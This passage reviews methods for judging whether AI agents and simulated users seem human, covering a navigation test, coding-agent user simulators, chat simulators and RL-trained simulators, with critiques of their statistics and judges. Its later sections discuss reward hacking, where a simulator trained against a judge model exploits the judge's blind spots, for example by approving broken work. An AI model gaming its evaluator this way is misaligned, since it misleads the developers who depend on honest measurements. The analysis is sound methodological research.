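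The last edit shows how easily a recorded test can go wrong. The agents' runs ended automatically, so only the human characters stood still at the end. A judge who noticed this could have scored 100% without looking at how anyone walked, even though the pause came from the recording method and not from how people navigate.

A classifier is even more likely to exploit something of this kind, since it learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. The same could happen with clicks and keystrokes if, for instance, one program logged the human sessions and another logged the agent's. If the two programs rounded times differently, a detector could appear excellent until it was tested on an agent session logged by the program used for the humans.

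Editing can also remove too much. If people had paused at the end to check the map, cutting the pause would have removed behaviour the test was meant to measure, so researchers need to know what caused a difference before they delete it. Devlin and colleagues, for example, cut the start of the journey to concentrate on movement over ground, so their results don't cover how naturally the agents jumped.

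### Two agents and sixty judges

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn rewards. They earned rewards for approaching and reaching the target, and lost points for falling off the map or taking too long. The rewards did not encourage them to move like people. They could walk forwards or turn by 30, 45 or 90 degrees.

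The agents differed in what they could perceive. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse 32-by-32-pixel image showing how far away things were. Devlin and colleagues expected the hybrid agent to behave more like a person because people also navigate by sight. Both agents learned to reach the target reliably, and the hybrid agent was about 10% faster.

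Sixty employees of Microsoft, the researchers' institution, acted as judges. Each watched ten pairs of side-by-side videos and decided which video in each pair was more likely to show a human player. In six of the pairs, thirty judges compared a human with the hybrid agent and identified the human 84% of the time. The other thirty compared a human with the symbolic agent and identified the human 77% of the time. In the remaining four pairs, both groups unknowingly compared the two agents. The first group chose the hybrid agent as more human 78% of the time, and the second group did so 62% of the time.

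In direct comparisons, judges found the hybrid agent more human than the symbolic agent, but its pass rate against real people was 16%, compared with 23% for the symbolic agent. Devlin and colleagues treat the direct comparisons as confirming their prediction and don't discuss the conflict. The choice of videos may explain it. All thirty judges in a group saw the same six human–agent pairs, so one or two unusually clumsy walks could have shifted the whole group's accuracy. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), in an analysis that compared judges and could not account for chance differences among the videos.

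The agents that judges had already watched may also have affected their choices. The first group saw the hybrid agent in every pair, and the second saw the symbolic agent in every pair. Devlin and colleagues suspect that this exposure could explain why the two groups favoured the hybrid agent to different degrees.

### Six classifiers in place of the judges

A developer who changes an agent every day can't ask sixty people to judge each version, so Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to do it. Some received only the character's positions on the map, either one by one or in sequence, and others received frames of the video. Two used a single picture of the whole journey, either the path seen from above or a "bar code" that reduced each frame to one line.

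The researchers trained the classifiers to tell people from agents, then tested them on the videos the judges had seen. The appendix to *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* reports how often each classifier identified the person and how often it agreed with the majority of judges about which of the two agents was more human. The figures are averages over five training runs, and guessing would score 50% on both measures.

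| What the classifier received | Person identified | Agreement with judges on agent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one by one | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Positions in sequence | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Video frames, one by one | 63.3% | 22.5% |
| Video frames in sequence | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Path seen from above | 58.3% | 52.5% |
| Bar code of the video | 71.7% | 47.5% |

The best classifiers were about as accurate as an individual judge but less accurate than the judges as a group, whose majority picked the person in all twelve human–agent pairs.

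Classifiers that used only positions worked better than those that used video, even though the judges saw video. During training, the position classifiers had done worse than the rest on held-back recordings, but those recordings came from the same four players and the same saved versions of the agents. With new players and a new version of the agents, the classifiers that used images lost their advantage. Devlin and colleagues think the image classifiers had probably learned too many details of the training videos. If the researchers had not split the data by player, they might have chosen the wrong classifier.

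None of the six classifiers could reproduce the judges' preferences between the two agents. A classifier needs only one dependable difference to tell people from agents. For instance, both agents turned by fixed angles, and a classifier might recognise either of them from that alone. But that wouldn't help it predict which agent looked more natural to a judge, who might care more about whether the character bumped into things.

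The training also did not reward the classifiers for matching the judges' preferences. The training data included no judges' verdicts, and every agent recording had the same label, "agent", whether it came from the symbolic or the hybrid version. A classifier could therefore label every training recording correctly while rating the hybrid agent as less human-like than the symbolic one.

The test itself may account for some of this failure, however. It had only eight pairs of agents, so a classifier's score in a single run could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points. The judges also disagreed among themselves, and no classifier can consistently match a majority if that majority is partly due to luck. Even so, these classifiers would be little help to a developer who wants to know which of two versions of an agent walks more naturally, since they could correctly label both as machines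 and still rank them in the wrong order.

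## Simulated users of coding agents

A coding agent writes, edits and runs software on a user's instructions. In the tests below, the judge assesses the user in the session, who may be a person or a simulation. The trace is mostly text, but besides the user's wording it shows when the user steps in, what the user accepts without objection, and when the user stops.

### Why recorded messages cannot be reused

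Most coding benchmarks give the agent a complete task description and then check its code. But developers often start with a rough request, then look at the result, add conditions and correct mistakes. Thousands of recordings of such sessions are public, but sending a recorded user's messages, one after another, to each new agent may not be enough to test it.

This can fail as early as the second message. Suppose the recorded agent committed its changes (saved them to the project's history) too early, and the user told it to undo the commit. A more careful agent would not have committed anything, so the message would make no sense. Another agent may already have done what the third message asks for. Wu and colleagues conclude that each later message must depend on what the new agent has done and still serve the original user's goal.

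In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues built a simulated user that begins with vague instructions and gradually reveals its requirements. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) assigns the simulated user a role based on patterns in real sessions and shows it the agent's latest code changes before each message. *VibeSWEBench* turns recorded failures into separate single-message tasks that keep the person's own corrections, with no simulated user. The wording is therefore genuine, but nobody reacts to the new agent's mistakes.

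### How SWE-Together's simulator works

Wu and colleagues turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks. They kept only sessions with a clear goal, a recoverable version of the code and an outcome they could check, so their benchmark provides little evidence about vague or open-ended work.

Each task opens with the real user's first request. Whenever the agent finishes a turn, the benchmark consults the simulator, a language model, once. The simulator's input has three parts:

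- Notes on the recorded session, which stay the same throughout: who the user is, what the user wanted, and what led the user to step in.
- A summary of the agent's latest turn: what it did, what it told the user and what changed in the code.
- A memory of earlier turns, including the simulator's own messages and silences.

The simulator then picks one of five actions:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
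| No-op | The simulator stays silent, and the agent gets a neutral prompt to continue |
| Question | It asks for clarification |
| Redirect | It steers the agent away from an unproductive approach |
| New requirement | It adds a follow-up request |
| Check external | It asks the agent to inspect something external |

The simulator stays silent by default. For example, if the recorded user complained that a change had broken the Windows version, the simulator should raise this complaint only after the new agent breaks the Windows version too. Staying silent doesn't use up any of the recorded follow-ups, so the simulator can still raise them later. It cannot interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit files or look at the screen.

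The timing affects the agents' results, because the benchmark also counts how often the simulated user has to correct each agent. If the simulated user doesn't object when a person would have, a bad agent looks easy to work with. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a softer nudge as 0.2. With this weighting, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per task and MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17. Across seven models, the count correlated at −0.92 with the share of tasks solved.

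### Testing the simulator on people

Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. They used 52 tasks, each replayed with three different agents, which made 156 pairs and 312 forced choices. The pass rate, the share of choices in which annotators took the simulated user for the real one, was 46%, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. Because the interval includes 50%, they call simulated and real users "generally indistinguishable".

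But the interval also includes 42%, which would mean that annotators are right 58% of the time. The experiment was too small to tell these apart. If the annotators' true accuracy was 54%, a test with 312 independent choices would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. Finding a significant difference 80% of the time would take about 1,200 choices.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which was not fixed in advance. The 90% interval runs from about 41.4% to 50.6%, which fits within a margin of 10 points (40% to 60%) but not 5 points (45% to 55%). The narrowest margin it fits within is about 8.6 points.

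Even the pass at 10 points depends on treating all 312 choices as independent, as these intervals do. Each task contributed six choices, and the same recorded session presumably appeared in all six. If choices on the same task had a correlation of just 0.13, the 90% interval would extend below 40% and the simulator would no longer pass.

Repeated choices by the same annotator are a bigger concern. If the four annotators shared the work equally, each made 78 choices, and a correlation of only 0.01 within each annotator's choices would be enough to overturn the pass. A correlation of about that size would arise if annotators' true accuracies typically differed from the average by five percentage points, and four annotators are too few to rule out such differences.

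The test gives good evidence that these annotators couldn't easily spot the simulator, since an accuracy of 70% is hard to reconcile with the data. It doesn't show that the two kinds of session are alike.

### A language model as judge

Kim and colleagues later ran a different test on SWE-Together's simulator and their own, SWE-WhatIf. They objected that SWE-Together's simulator can vary when it sends messages but must follow the content and order of the recorded ones. SWE-WhatIf works from a list of the outcomes the user wanted, each with the criteria for accepting it and the conditions that led the user to ask for it. After each agent turn, a language model checks the criteria and conditions, the program updates the list, and the model writes a reply in the user's style.

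In one recorded session, for example, a code review suggested adding a short hint to a help message, and the user asked for the hint. In one replay, the new agent's review didn't suggest the hint, and the simulated user never brought it up. In another, the review suggested it, and the simulated user asked for it.

The comparison covered 89 recorded sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together. It also included a version of the SWE-Interact simulator and a "goal-prompted" one, which received the list of outcomes and criteria with a plain instruction to reply as the user. The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which compared real and simulated versions of each interaction by the method of Dou and colleagues. These are the Turing distances, in percentage points:

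| Simulator | Whole sessions | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together | 47.8 | 26.3 |
| Goal-prompted | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| SWE-Interact | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| SWE-WhatIf without the user's writing style | 24.7 | 19.3 |

The largest possible distance is 50, so the judge told SWE-Together's simulator apart from real users almost perfectly over whole sessions. Four people judging the same simulator design had been right 54% of the time.

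Writing style doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between simulators. When SWE-WhatIf ran without its style profile, its replies resembled the real user's style less, but the judge found them no easier to spot as simulated.

The simulators also made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check the replays for four kinds of error. The table gives the share of replays with at least one such error.

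| Simulator | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Let the agent carry on | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

SWE-Together's simulator rarely asked for things too early (5.6%), but in nearly every replay (96.1%) it was passive at some point where the real user had stepped in, or kept the session going after the real user had stopped. When the new agent left the recorded path, no recorded message fitted, so the simulator mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue. A model labelled the replays, and its labels are only fairly reliable. On 100 replays, its agreement with one of the researchers was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That level of labelling error is too small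 to explain the gap between the two rates.

### How errors build up over a session

A real developer might well type "ok, go on" once, but would be less likely to reply that way for a whole session without objecting where most people would. The passive replies appeared throughout SWE-Together's sessions, not just towards the end, so the judge saw the same clue repeatedly. This probably explains much of the rise from 26.3 to 47.8 points.

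Simulators can also drift because each reply follows their own earlier replies. To measure this, Kim and colleagues had each simulator write three replies in a row and compared them with the real user's three. Similarity to the real user fell from 51.3 to 40.4 out of 100 for SWE-Together and from 53.2 to 44.9 for SWE-WhatIf. Some of this drop may come from the test itself, because the agent's turns were fixed recordings. By the second reply, the agent was answering a message the simulated user hadn't sent.

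### Why the two tests disagree

The language model may be the better judge, but differences between the two tests also made the simulator easier to spot in the second one.

Kim and colleagues used only sessions in which the real user had objected to something. For the whole-session comparison, they also instructed the new agent to repeat the actions the user had objected to. A simulator that tends to keep quiet will stand out most in sessions like these.

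They also had every simulator reply after each agent turn, whereas SWE-Together's original design lets its simulator say nothing. Some of its silences may therefore have become neutral prompts telling the agent to continue, though Wu and colleagues don't say whether these prompts appeared in the sessions they showed the human annotators. The second test also used different agents and probably ran the simulator on a different language model. For 24 of the 89 tasks, another model had to write the simulator's instructions.

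Clues in the agent's half of the conversation are a less likely explanation. A judge could have used differences between the recorded agents and the new one to tell recordings from replays, but the same clues were available for SWE-WhatIf, whose distance was only 24.7 points.

Zhou and colleagues found separate evidence that people miss a lot in long sessions. They showed raters two simulated replays of the same session, one with a planted fault, and asked which was faulty. The raters were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half a correct answer. Even when the fault was that the user switched to another language after the opening message, they were right only 68% of the time. Wu's annotators could easily have overlooked something as subtle as a missing complaint. Giving GPT-6 Luna the original 156 pairs would show how much of the disagreement is due to the judge.

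Either way, the passivity seems to affect how useful the simulator is for comparing agents. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that had annoyed the user and one told to avoid them. They scored each replay on how much of the work the agent completed and how many messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf's simulator, the agent told to avoid the annoying actions won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With SWE-Together's, it won 55.6%, which was not significantly above 50%.

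SWE-WhatIf also includes a study in which 16 users of coding agents supplied their own sessions and rated replies from simulations of themselves. They rated 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found the simulation wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it persisted with things they would have dropped. One simulated user kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access. The participants knew the replies were simulated, so this wasn't a Turing test, but few other judges could know as well what the real user would have said.

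### Intent Coverage

Wu and colleagues have a second measure of their simulator, Intent Coverage, which concerns what the simulated user asks for and not how human it seems. They break the recorded session into separate requests and match the simulator's messages against them:

Intent Coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision

Recall is the weighted share of the original requests that the simulator expresses, and precision measures how closely its messages keep to what the original user wanted. The score was between 0.70 and 0.72 with six of the seven agents and 0.68 with GPT-5.5. Recall was about 0.73, so the simulator left out roughly a quarter of what the real users had asked for.

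The simulator accounts for only part of this shortfall. If an agent adds the tests without being told, the simulated user has no need to ask for them. A real developer who repeated the session with a new agent would probably also score below 1, and without that human score it's hard to say how good 0.70 is. The researchers mainly use the measure to check that the simulator treats different agents alike, and the narrow range of scores supports that.

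A simulator can do well in a Turing test despite mediocre Intent Coverage because nothing in a session shows that a request is missing. The annotators had to pick the real user, not compare the two sessions' requests. A session with three sensible requests looks fine even if the real user made four.

A simulator could also have perfect recall and still be obvious to any judge, for example by pasting all the user's requests into its first message. The goal-prompted simulator came close to this. It left out requests in about half as many replays as SWE-Together's simulator did, but its Turing distance on single replies was 16 points larger.

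Zhou and colleagues planted faults in simulated users and found that each measure missed some of them. The sessions included design and media projects as well as software. Cutting sessions short lowered recall by 0.15 but raised precision by 0.21, because a user who says less has fewer chances to stray. With the 70/30 weighting, the two changes would lower Intent Coverage by only about 0.04. In another case, the real user wanted a YouTube channel about alternate history, but the simulated user asked for one about internet mysteries. The simulated user still requested a name, a logo and a banner, and its recall was 1.00.

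The Turing-style judge was 9 percentage points less likely to spot simulated users who were told to approve broken work. Even without such instructions, one simulated user who had asked for a logo and banner replied "perfect" both to an agent that had delivered the two image files and to one that had only written prompts for an image generator and whose project folder was empty.

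## Simulated chat users and training against the judge

When someone asks an assistant for help with a maths problem or a letter, the record contains only the messages, their order and the point at which the person stops, which is less than a programmer leaves. Language models do most of the judging of simulated chat users because human judges are expensive. Researchers can also use a judge that scores thousands of replies cheaply to train the simulator, but the simulator then learns from any mistakes the judge makes.

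### A language model compares two conversations

To build SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues recorded 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In about half of them, the assistant tutored the person through a maths problem, and in the rest it helped them write a document such as an email or a blog post. GPT-4o then played the same users in new conversations. Separately, GPT-4o acted as the judge, comparing a real conversation with a simulated one and deciding which involved the real user.

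The judge sees each pair in both orders. If it picks the same conversation both times, that is the verdict. If it picks the same position both times, the two verdicts conflict, and the more confident one counts. For example, the judge might pick the conversation shown first both times, with 90% confidence when that is the real user's and 60% when it is the simulated user's. The 90% verdict counts, and it is correct. The bias toward the first position affects both runs equally, so the 30-point difference presumably comes from the conversations themselves. The method depends on the judge's own confidence estimates, which may not be reliable.

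Simulated users with simple instructions were too wordy and too polite. In the maths conversations, they wrote about 88 words per message, while real users wrote about 16. The researchers then gave the simulator a profile of each user, with details such as writing habits and how often the user asked for clarification. The best profile for maths brought the average down to about 24 words. Other habits, such as making grammar mistakes or avoiding formal maths notation, were harder to copy. Longer profiles didn't always help, because they led the simulator to follow fewer of the instructions about how to interact.

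Each profile comes from the conversation that the simulator is about to replay. The test therefore measures how well a model can imitate a user whose session is already recorded, which is easier than inventing a believable new user.

### Do simulated users lead to the same ratings?

SimulatorArena also tests whether simulated users lead to the same ratings of assistants as real users do. Even an unconvincing simulator could be useful if it showed which assistant was better.

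The real users rated their assistant from 1 to 10 after each conversation. GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations from their transcripts. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings for each combination of assistant and difficulty level, or assistant and document type, which made 27 groups per task. They then compared the two sets of averages using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the groups rank in the same order in both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With user profiles, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

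Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rater rather than the simulated users. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Once a model was giving the ratings, replacing the real users with simulated ones lowered the correlation only a little further in tutoring, but more in document writing.

The document result is also weaker than it looks. People rated seven of the nine assistants similarly, and only the two Phi-3 models, small models from Microsoft, stood out. If people put those two last for every document type, a simulator that did the same and ranked the others at random would score about 0.52 on average. The simulator without a profile scored 0.55, only slightly more. The higher figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of several profiles using the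 same conversations.

Individual ratings would have been much harder to match, because people disagree. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of cases. In 35% of cases, only one of them reached the right answer. A simulator whose rating differs from one person's may still be behaving like another person.

### Comparing a conversation with itself

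Before trusting a judge's preference for real users, it helps to know how the judge responds to two identical conversations. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included two controls that test this, in which the judge compares either a human conversation or a simulated one with an identical copy.

The controls work best with MirrorBench's similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two identical conversations should score close to 1. If a judge gives them only 0.8, a simulated user's score of 0.75 is close to what that judge gives a perfect match.

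Comparisons of identical conversations are less useful for MirrorBench's forced choice, which also allows a tie. If a judge always picked the first conversation, each copy would still win about half the time because MirrorBench randomises the order, and the average would look perfect. Counting how often the first position wins would reveal this bias.

Comparing identical copies also can't show whether the judge prefers a certain kind of user. If it favours long or polite messages, that preference won't affect its choice when both conversations are equally long and polite. Comparing two different people would be more informative, particularly if one wrote at length and the other in fragments.

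Hathidara and colleagues also propose using the controls to rescale the win rate, which is the pass rate with ties counted as half:

adjusted score = (win rate − machine control) / (human control − machine control)

They then limit the result to between 0 and 1. But both controls should be close to 0.5, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. With a machine control of 0.50 and a human control of 0.51, a win rate of 0.52 gives an adjusted score of 1, and a win rate of 0.49 gives 0. The plain win rate, which they also report, is easier to interpret.

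Changing the judge revealed more, because the same simulator could seem more or less human than real people depending on which model judged it. When GPT-4o played the user, its similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across four judge models, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score. In the forced choices, GPT-4o and GPT-5 favoured the simulated users over the real ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little preference or favoured the real users.

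Claude Sonnet 4 also judged simulated users it had played itself. It preferred them to real users 65% of the time in one set of conversations and 62% in another. However, it rated them less similar to the real users than GPT-4o's simulated users were. It may have responded to features of its own style, or it may apply a fixed standard for how users write.

Another experiment shows how a simulated user can seem human while pursuing the wrong goal. Normally the simulator received a few sentences about the user's goal and personality, but in one version it received only a short topic. In one conversation, the real user had said that Mark is faster than Mary and Mary is faster than Joe, and asked whether Joe is faster than Mark. Given only the topic, the simulated user asked whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah was faster, which a person could easily ask but which has nothing to do with Mark and Joe.

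In a set of conversations about web searches, reducing the description to a topic raised Claude's win rate from 62% to 84% and lowered its similarity score from 0.21 to 0.19. Hathidara and colleagues treat a higher win rate as better, but by Turing distance the result is worse, because the win rate moved from 12 to 34 percentage points away from chance.

The judge's verdicts partly agree with people's. Human annotators rated 50 to 100 conversations in each of four conditions, and their forced choices correlated with Claude Sonnet 4's at 0.53 to 0.67. That is close enough for rough comparisons, but it leaves plenty of room for biases specific to the judge.

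### Using the verdict as a reward

Wang and colleagues used a language model's verdict to train a simulated user, a method they call Turing-RL. They started with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and first taught it to imitate real users' replies. It then practised on conversations with chat assistants and discussions on Reddit, in four steps:

1. The simulator reads the current conversation, examples of the user's earlier messages and a short description of the user.
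2. It writes four possible replies.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, compares each one with the reply the user actually wrote, using the seven-point scale described earlier, on which higher scores favour the simulated reply.
4. The training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and replies like the others less likely.

The judge's score s becomes a reward as follows:

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

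A score of 1 earns no reward, a 4 earns 0.5, and anything from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. The cap is meant to discourage reward hacking, in which the simulator learns to raise its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues saw this in early runs, before settling on the final design. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, so the simulator couldn't benefit from a judge's preference for a particular length.

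The cap reduces the incentive to seem more human than people but doesn't remove it, because a 5 still gets more reward than a 4. Even a cap at 4 would leave some incentive, because a simulator that exactly matched real users would sometimes score 3 by chance, and would do so less often if it seemed slightly more human than they do.

The training method can also magnify small preferences. It scales each reward against the rewards for the other three replies to the same message. Suppose three replies score 3 and the fourth scores 4. Leaving aside the length penalty, training reinforces the fourth reply as strongly as if it had scored 7, because the scaling removes the size of the gap. If the judge slightly prefers replies without capital letters, and the four replies are otherwise equally good, training will push towards lower case as strongly as it would towards a real improvement.

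### What 360 people chose

Wang and colleagues then recruited 360 people to judge the results. Each judge saw examples of a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, and had to say which one the user had written. The table shows how often they picked the simulated reply.

| How the simulator learned | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real replies only | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
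| Then rewarded by the Turing judge | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the Turing reward improved on imitation alone and brought the simulator's win rate to chance, but the similarity reward did about as well. On chat, the simulator trained with the Turing reward had a significantly higher win rate than the other two, which were already at chance. Wang and colleagues count this as a success, but by Turing distance the extra training moved the simulator from 1 point away from real users to 7, because people now picked its replies more often than chance.

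This doesn't prove that the simulator had learned a trick. Real users can be hard to recognise because they do unexpected things. In one published example, the real user changed the subject, while all the simulators asked about the assistant's last answer. A judge who expects people to stay on topic would pick one of the simulated replies as the human one.

The researchers also compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human judges, using the majority verdict of about six people for each of 50 users per dataset. Claude was at least as accurate as people in most cases, and about equal on chat replies from the simulator trained with the Turing reward. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because the researchers left out its "can't decide" scores (4), while the people had to choose every time.

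### Training without a Turing judge

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a simulated customer without using a judge to assess whether it seemed human. Their data came from a mobile app where customers talk to merchants' service agents, and the outcome of interest was whether the customer left contact details. The simulator first learned to imitate real customers, then held complete conversations with an assistant. Training rewarded it for matching the recorded customer's interest in the offer, both during the conversation and at the end, and for formatting its output correctly.

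Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given each message in the real conversations a score for how interested the customer seemed. The simulator produced a similar score with every message. To compare the two series, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress one series to fit the other without changing the order. For instance, a real customer's scores might go 2, 2, 3, 4 and a simulated customer's 2, 3, 4. The method matches the simulated 2 with both real ones and finds no mismatch, apart from the difference in length. The reward for the course of the conversation is

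η × exp(−α × [D + β × |T* − T|] / T)

where D is the total mismatch after this alignment, and T and T* are the numbers of turns in the real and simulated conversations. α and β set how severely the reward falls, and η lowers it for simulated customers whose interest barely changes.

Annotators then compared a real and a simulated conversation for the same customer profile and had to pick the real one, in a test covering 500 sessions. They identified general-purpose models playing the customer in more than 98% of cases, largely because the models were too tidy, cooperative and informative. They identified the simulator 61.8% of the time when it had been trained only by imitation, and 49.5% of the time after the full training. If the 49.5% comes from 500 independent choices, its 90% interval is about 46% to 53%, which is within 5 points of the 50% expected from guessing.

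The version trained only by imitation was already fairly hard to tell from real customers, yet only 12% of its simulated customers left their contact details, compared with 51% of real ones. A business that relied on it would have greatly underestimated how often customers leave their details. After full training, the figure was 50.5%.

Because the reward compared the simulated customer's final level of interest with the real customer's, the match in outcomes partly shows that the training worked. The human Turing test is a more independent check, since the simulator wasn't rewarded for fooling people. Turing-RL did reward its simulator for passing a Turing-style test, so a measure of outcomes would have been the more independent check there.

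### Harder to spot, with lower marks for style

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained its simulator on a wider range of material. The researchers, mostly at Meta, first trained it to predict users' next messages in 21.2 million examples. They then used 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent a message or what they thought of the answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which rewarded 13 kinds of awkward but realistic behaviour, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

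In 41% of its early attempts, the simulator described the behaviour instead of showing it, writing something like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The researchers halved the reward for such replies, and the problem largely disappeared within the first 50 training steps.

The table compares the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS with three leading general models and Osim-8B, another model built to simulate users. The first three columns of figures come from SimulatorArena's tests. The last column comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and shows the gap between an agent's success rates with simulated and real users, averaged over tasks of different difficulty.

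| Simulator | Writing style (out of 5) | Interaction style (out of 5) | Turing distance | Gap in agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 3.70 | 3.73 | 38.7 | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 42.3 | 20.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.88 | 3.91 | 46.7 | 19.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 48.7 | 18.8 points |
| Osim-8B | 3.31 | 3.28 | 48.7 | 13.5 points |

MIMESIS was harder to spot than the three general models, although they matched real users' style more closely. A simulator can match many details of style and still have one habit that gives it away. MIMESIS's Turing distance of 38.7 is still far from a pass. If the judge was right more often than wrong, it identified the real user about 89% of the time. Without the training in awkward behaviour, the distance was 41.0.

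Some of MIMESIS's advantage may come from its training. Its training tasks came from a collection that includes versions of SimulatorArena and MirrorBench, so it may have learned what scores well on those benchmarks. The general models probably had no comparable training.

The last two columns can rank simulators differently. The judge spotted Osim-8B almost every time, and more easily than it spotted Claude Opus 5, but Osim-8B better predicted how well the agent would do with real people. The two tests involve different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to choose a simulator by its Turing distance alone.

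### Learning the judge's habits

A simulator trained on a judge's verdicts can raise its score by behaving more like a person, or by behaving in ways the judge mistakes for human. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator might exploit blind spots in the judge. The judge that was worse at detecting simulated users when they approved broken work had such a blind spot. If its verdicts were used as rewards, a simulated user could learn to approve broken work, for example by praising an empty project folder.

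Using a different judge for the final evaluation catches tricks that work on only one model. Wang and colleagues trained against Qwen and evaluated with Claude, whose scores also favoured Turing-RL over the alternatives. Phan and colleagues changed judges for only part of their evaluation. GPT-5.5 judged their simulator, MIMESIS, during training and also judged parts of the broad benchmark on which it narrowly came first, with 65.7 points to Claude Opus 5's 64.9. For single replies, they used three other judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three preferred MIMESIS to each of eight rivals more often than the reverse, though one of the 24 differences was not statistically significant. The size of its lead varied a lot between judges, and against Osim-8B it was 45 percentage points with Claude and 18 with Gemini.

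Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, give an example of what can happen without an independent judge. They compared their own simulator, CUE, with one called PPol on a measure of natural behaviour. When both ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, PPol scored 0.89 and CUE 0.57. But PPol's designers had tuned it using the same list of behaviours that the measure looks for. PPol's lead disappeared in a Turing test with a language model as judge, where its distance was 17 points and CUE's was 14 (lower is better). The measure doesn't fully explain PPol's advantage, though, since PPol did better than CUE on both tests when the two simulators ran on GPT-5.4 Mini.

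Different language models may still share habits because they learned from much of the same text. Human judges provide an outside check, and both Turing-RL and TRACER used them. The Turing distances and comparisons of single replies for MIMESIS come from language models alone. But a human check could still approve a simulator with faults that a language model would have caught, since Claude was usually at least as good as people at recognising the real user in the Turing-RL experiment.

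Measures of usefulness don't depend on choosing a good judge, because they compare a system's results with simulated users to its results with real people. Phan and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users but 82% to 84% when leading general models played the user. A developer testing only with those models would have thought the agent much better than it was. They also found that agents trained with MIMESIS as the user scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. However, all nine users in that evaluation were simulated, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the agents trained with MIMESIS.

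Chen and colleagues asked people to play customers in 100 scenarios with seven assistants. They ranked the assistants by how often these customers left contact details, and the ranking was almost the same as with TRACER, with a correlation of 0.955. People playing a part may behave differently from customers spending their own money, and seven assistants are a small sample. Wang and colleagues tested how human-like their simulator was and how closely it resembled real users, including in task-oriented conversations, but they didn't measure whether it led to the same outcomes as real users.

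Matching the overall outcome rate isn't enough either. A simulator that left contact details at random in half of its conversations would come close to the real rate of 51% in TRACER's data, but it would match each customer's actual decision only about half the time. TRACER matched it 79% of the time. Kantharuban and Mueller also compare the reasons for failure, because an agent might fail equally often with real and simulated users but for different reasons. For example, it might fail real customers by misreading the refund policy, but fail simulated ones because they forget what they wanted. Developers couldn't tell from the matching success rates what to fix.

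## Shopping and office work compared action by action

A judge may recognise a simulated user without being able to say why, or may miss a difference that matters. If researchers have recordings of people doing the same task, they can leave out the judge and compare those recordings directly with the simulated user's.

### One session, three comparisons

Suppose a shopper wants a phone charger. She misspells her search, corrects it, looks at a white charger, reads the reviews and leaves without buying. The table shows this invented session next to a simulator's predictions, each based on her actual actions up to that point. The last column shows a session the simulator carried out by itself.

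| Step | Shopper | Prediction of her next action | Simulator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches "usb c chager" | – | Searches "usb c charger" |
| 2 | Searches "usb c charger" | Opens the black charger | Opens the black charger |
| 3 | Opens the white charger | Opens the black charger | Reads the reviews |
| 4 | Reads the reviews | Reads the reviews | Buys it |
| 5 | Closes the window | Buys it | – |

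Next-action accuracy is the share of predictions that match what the person did. Here one of four is right, so it is 25%.

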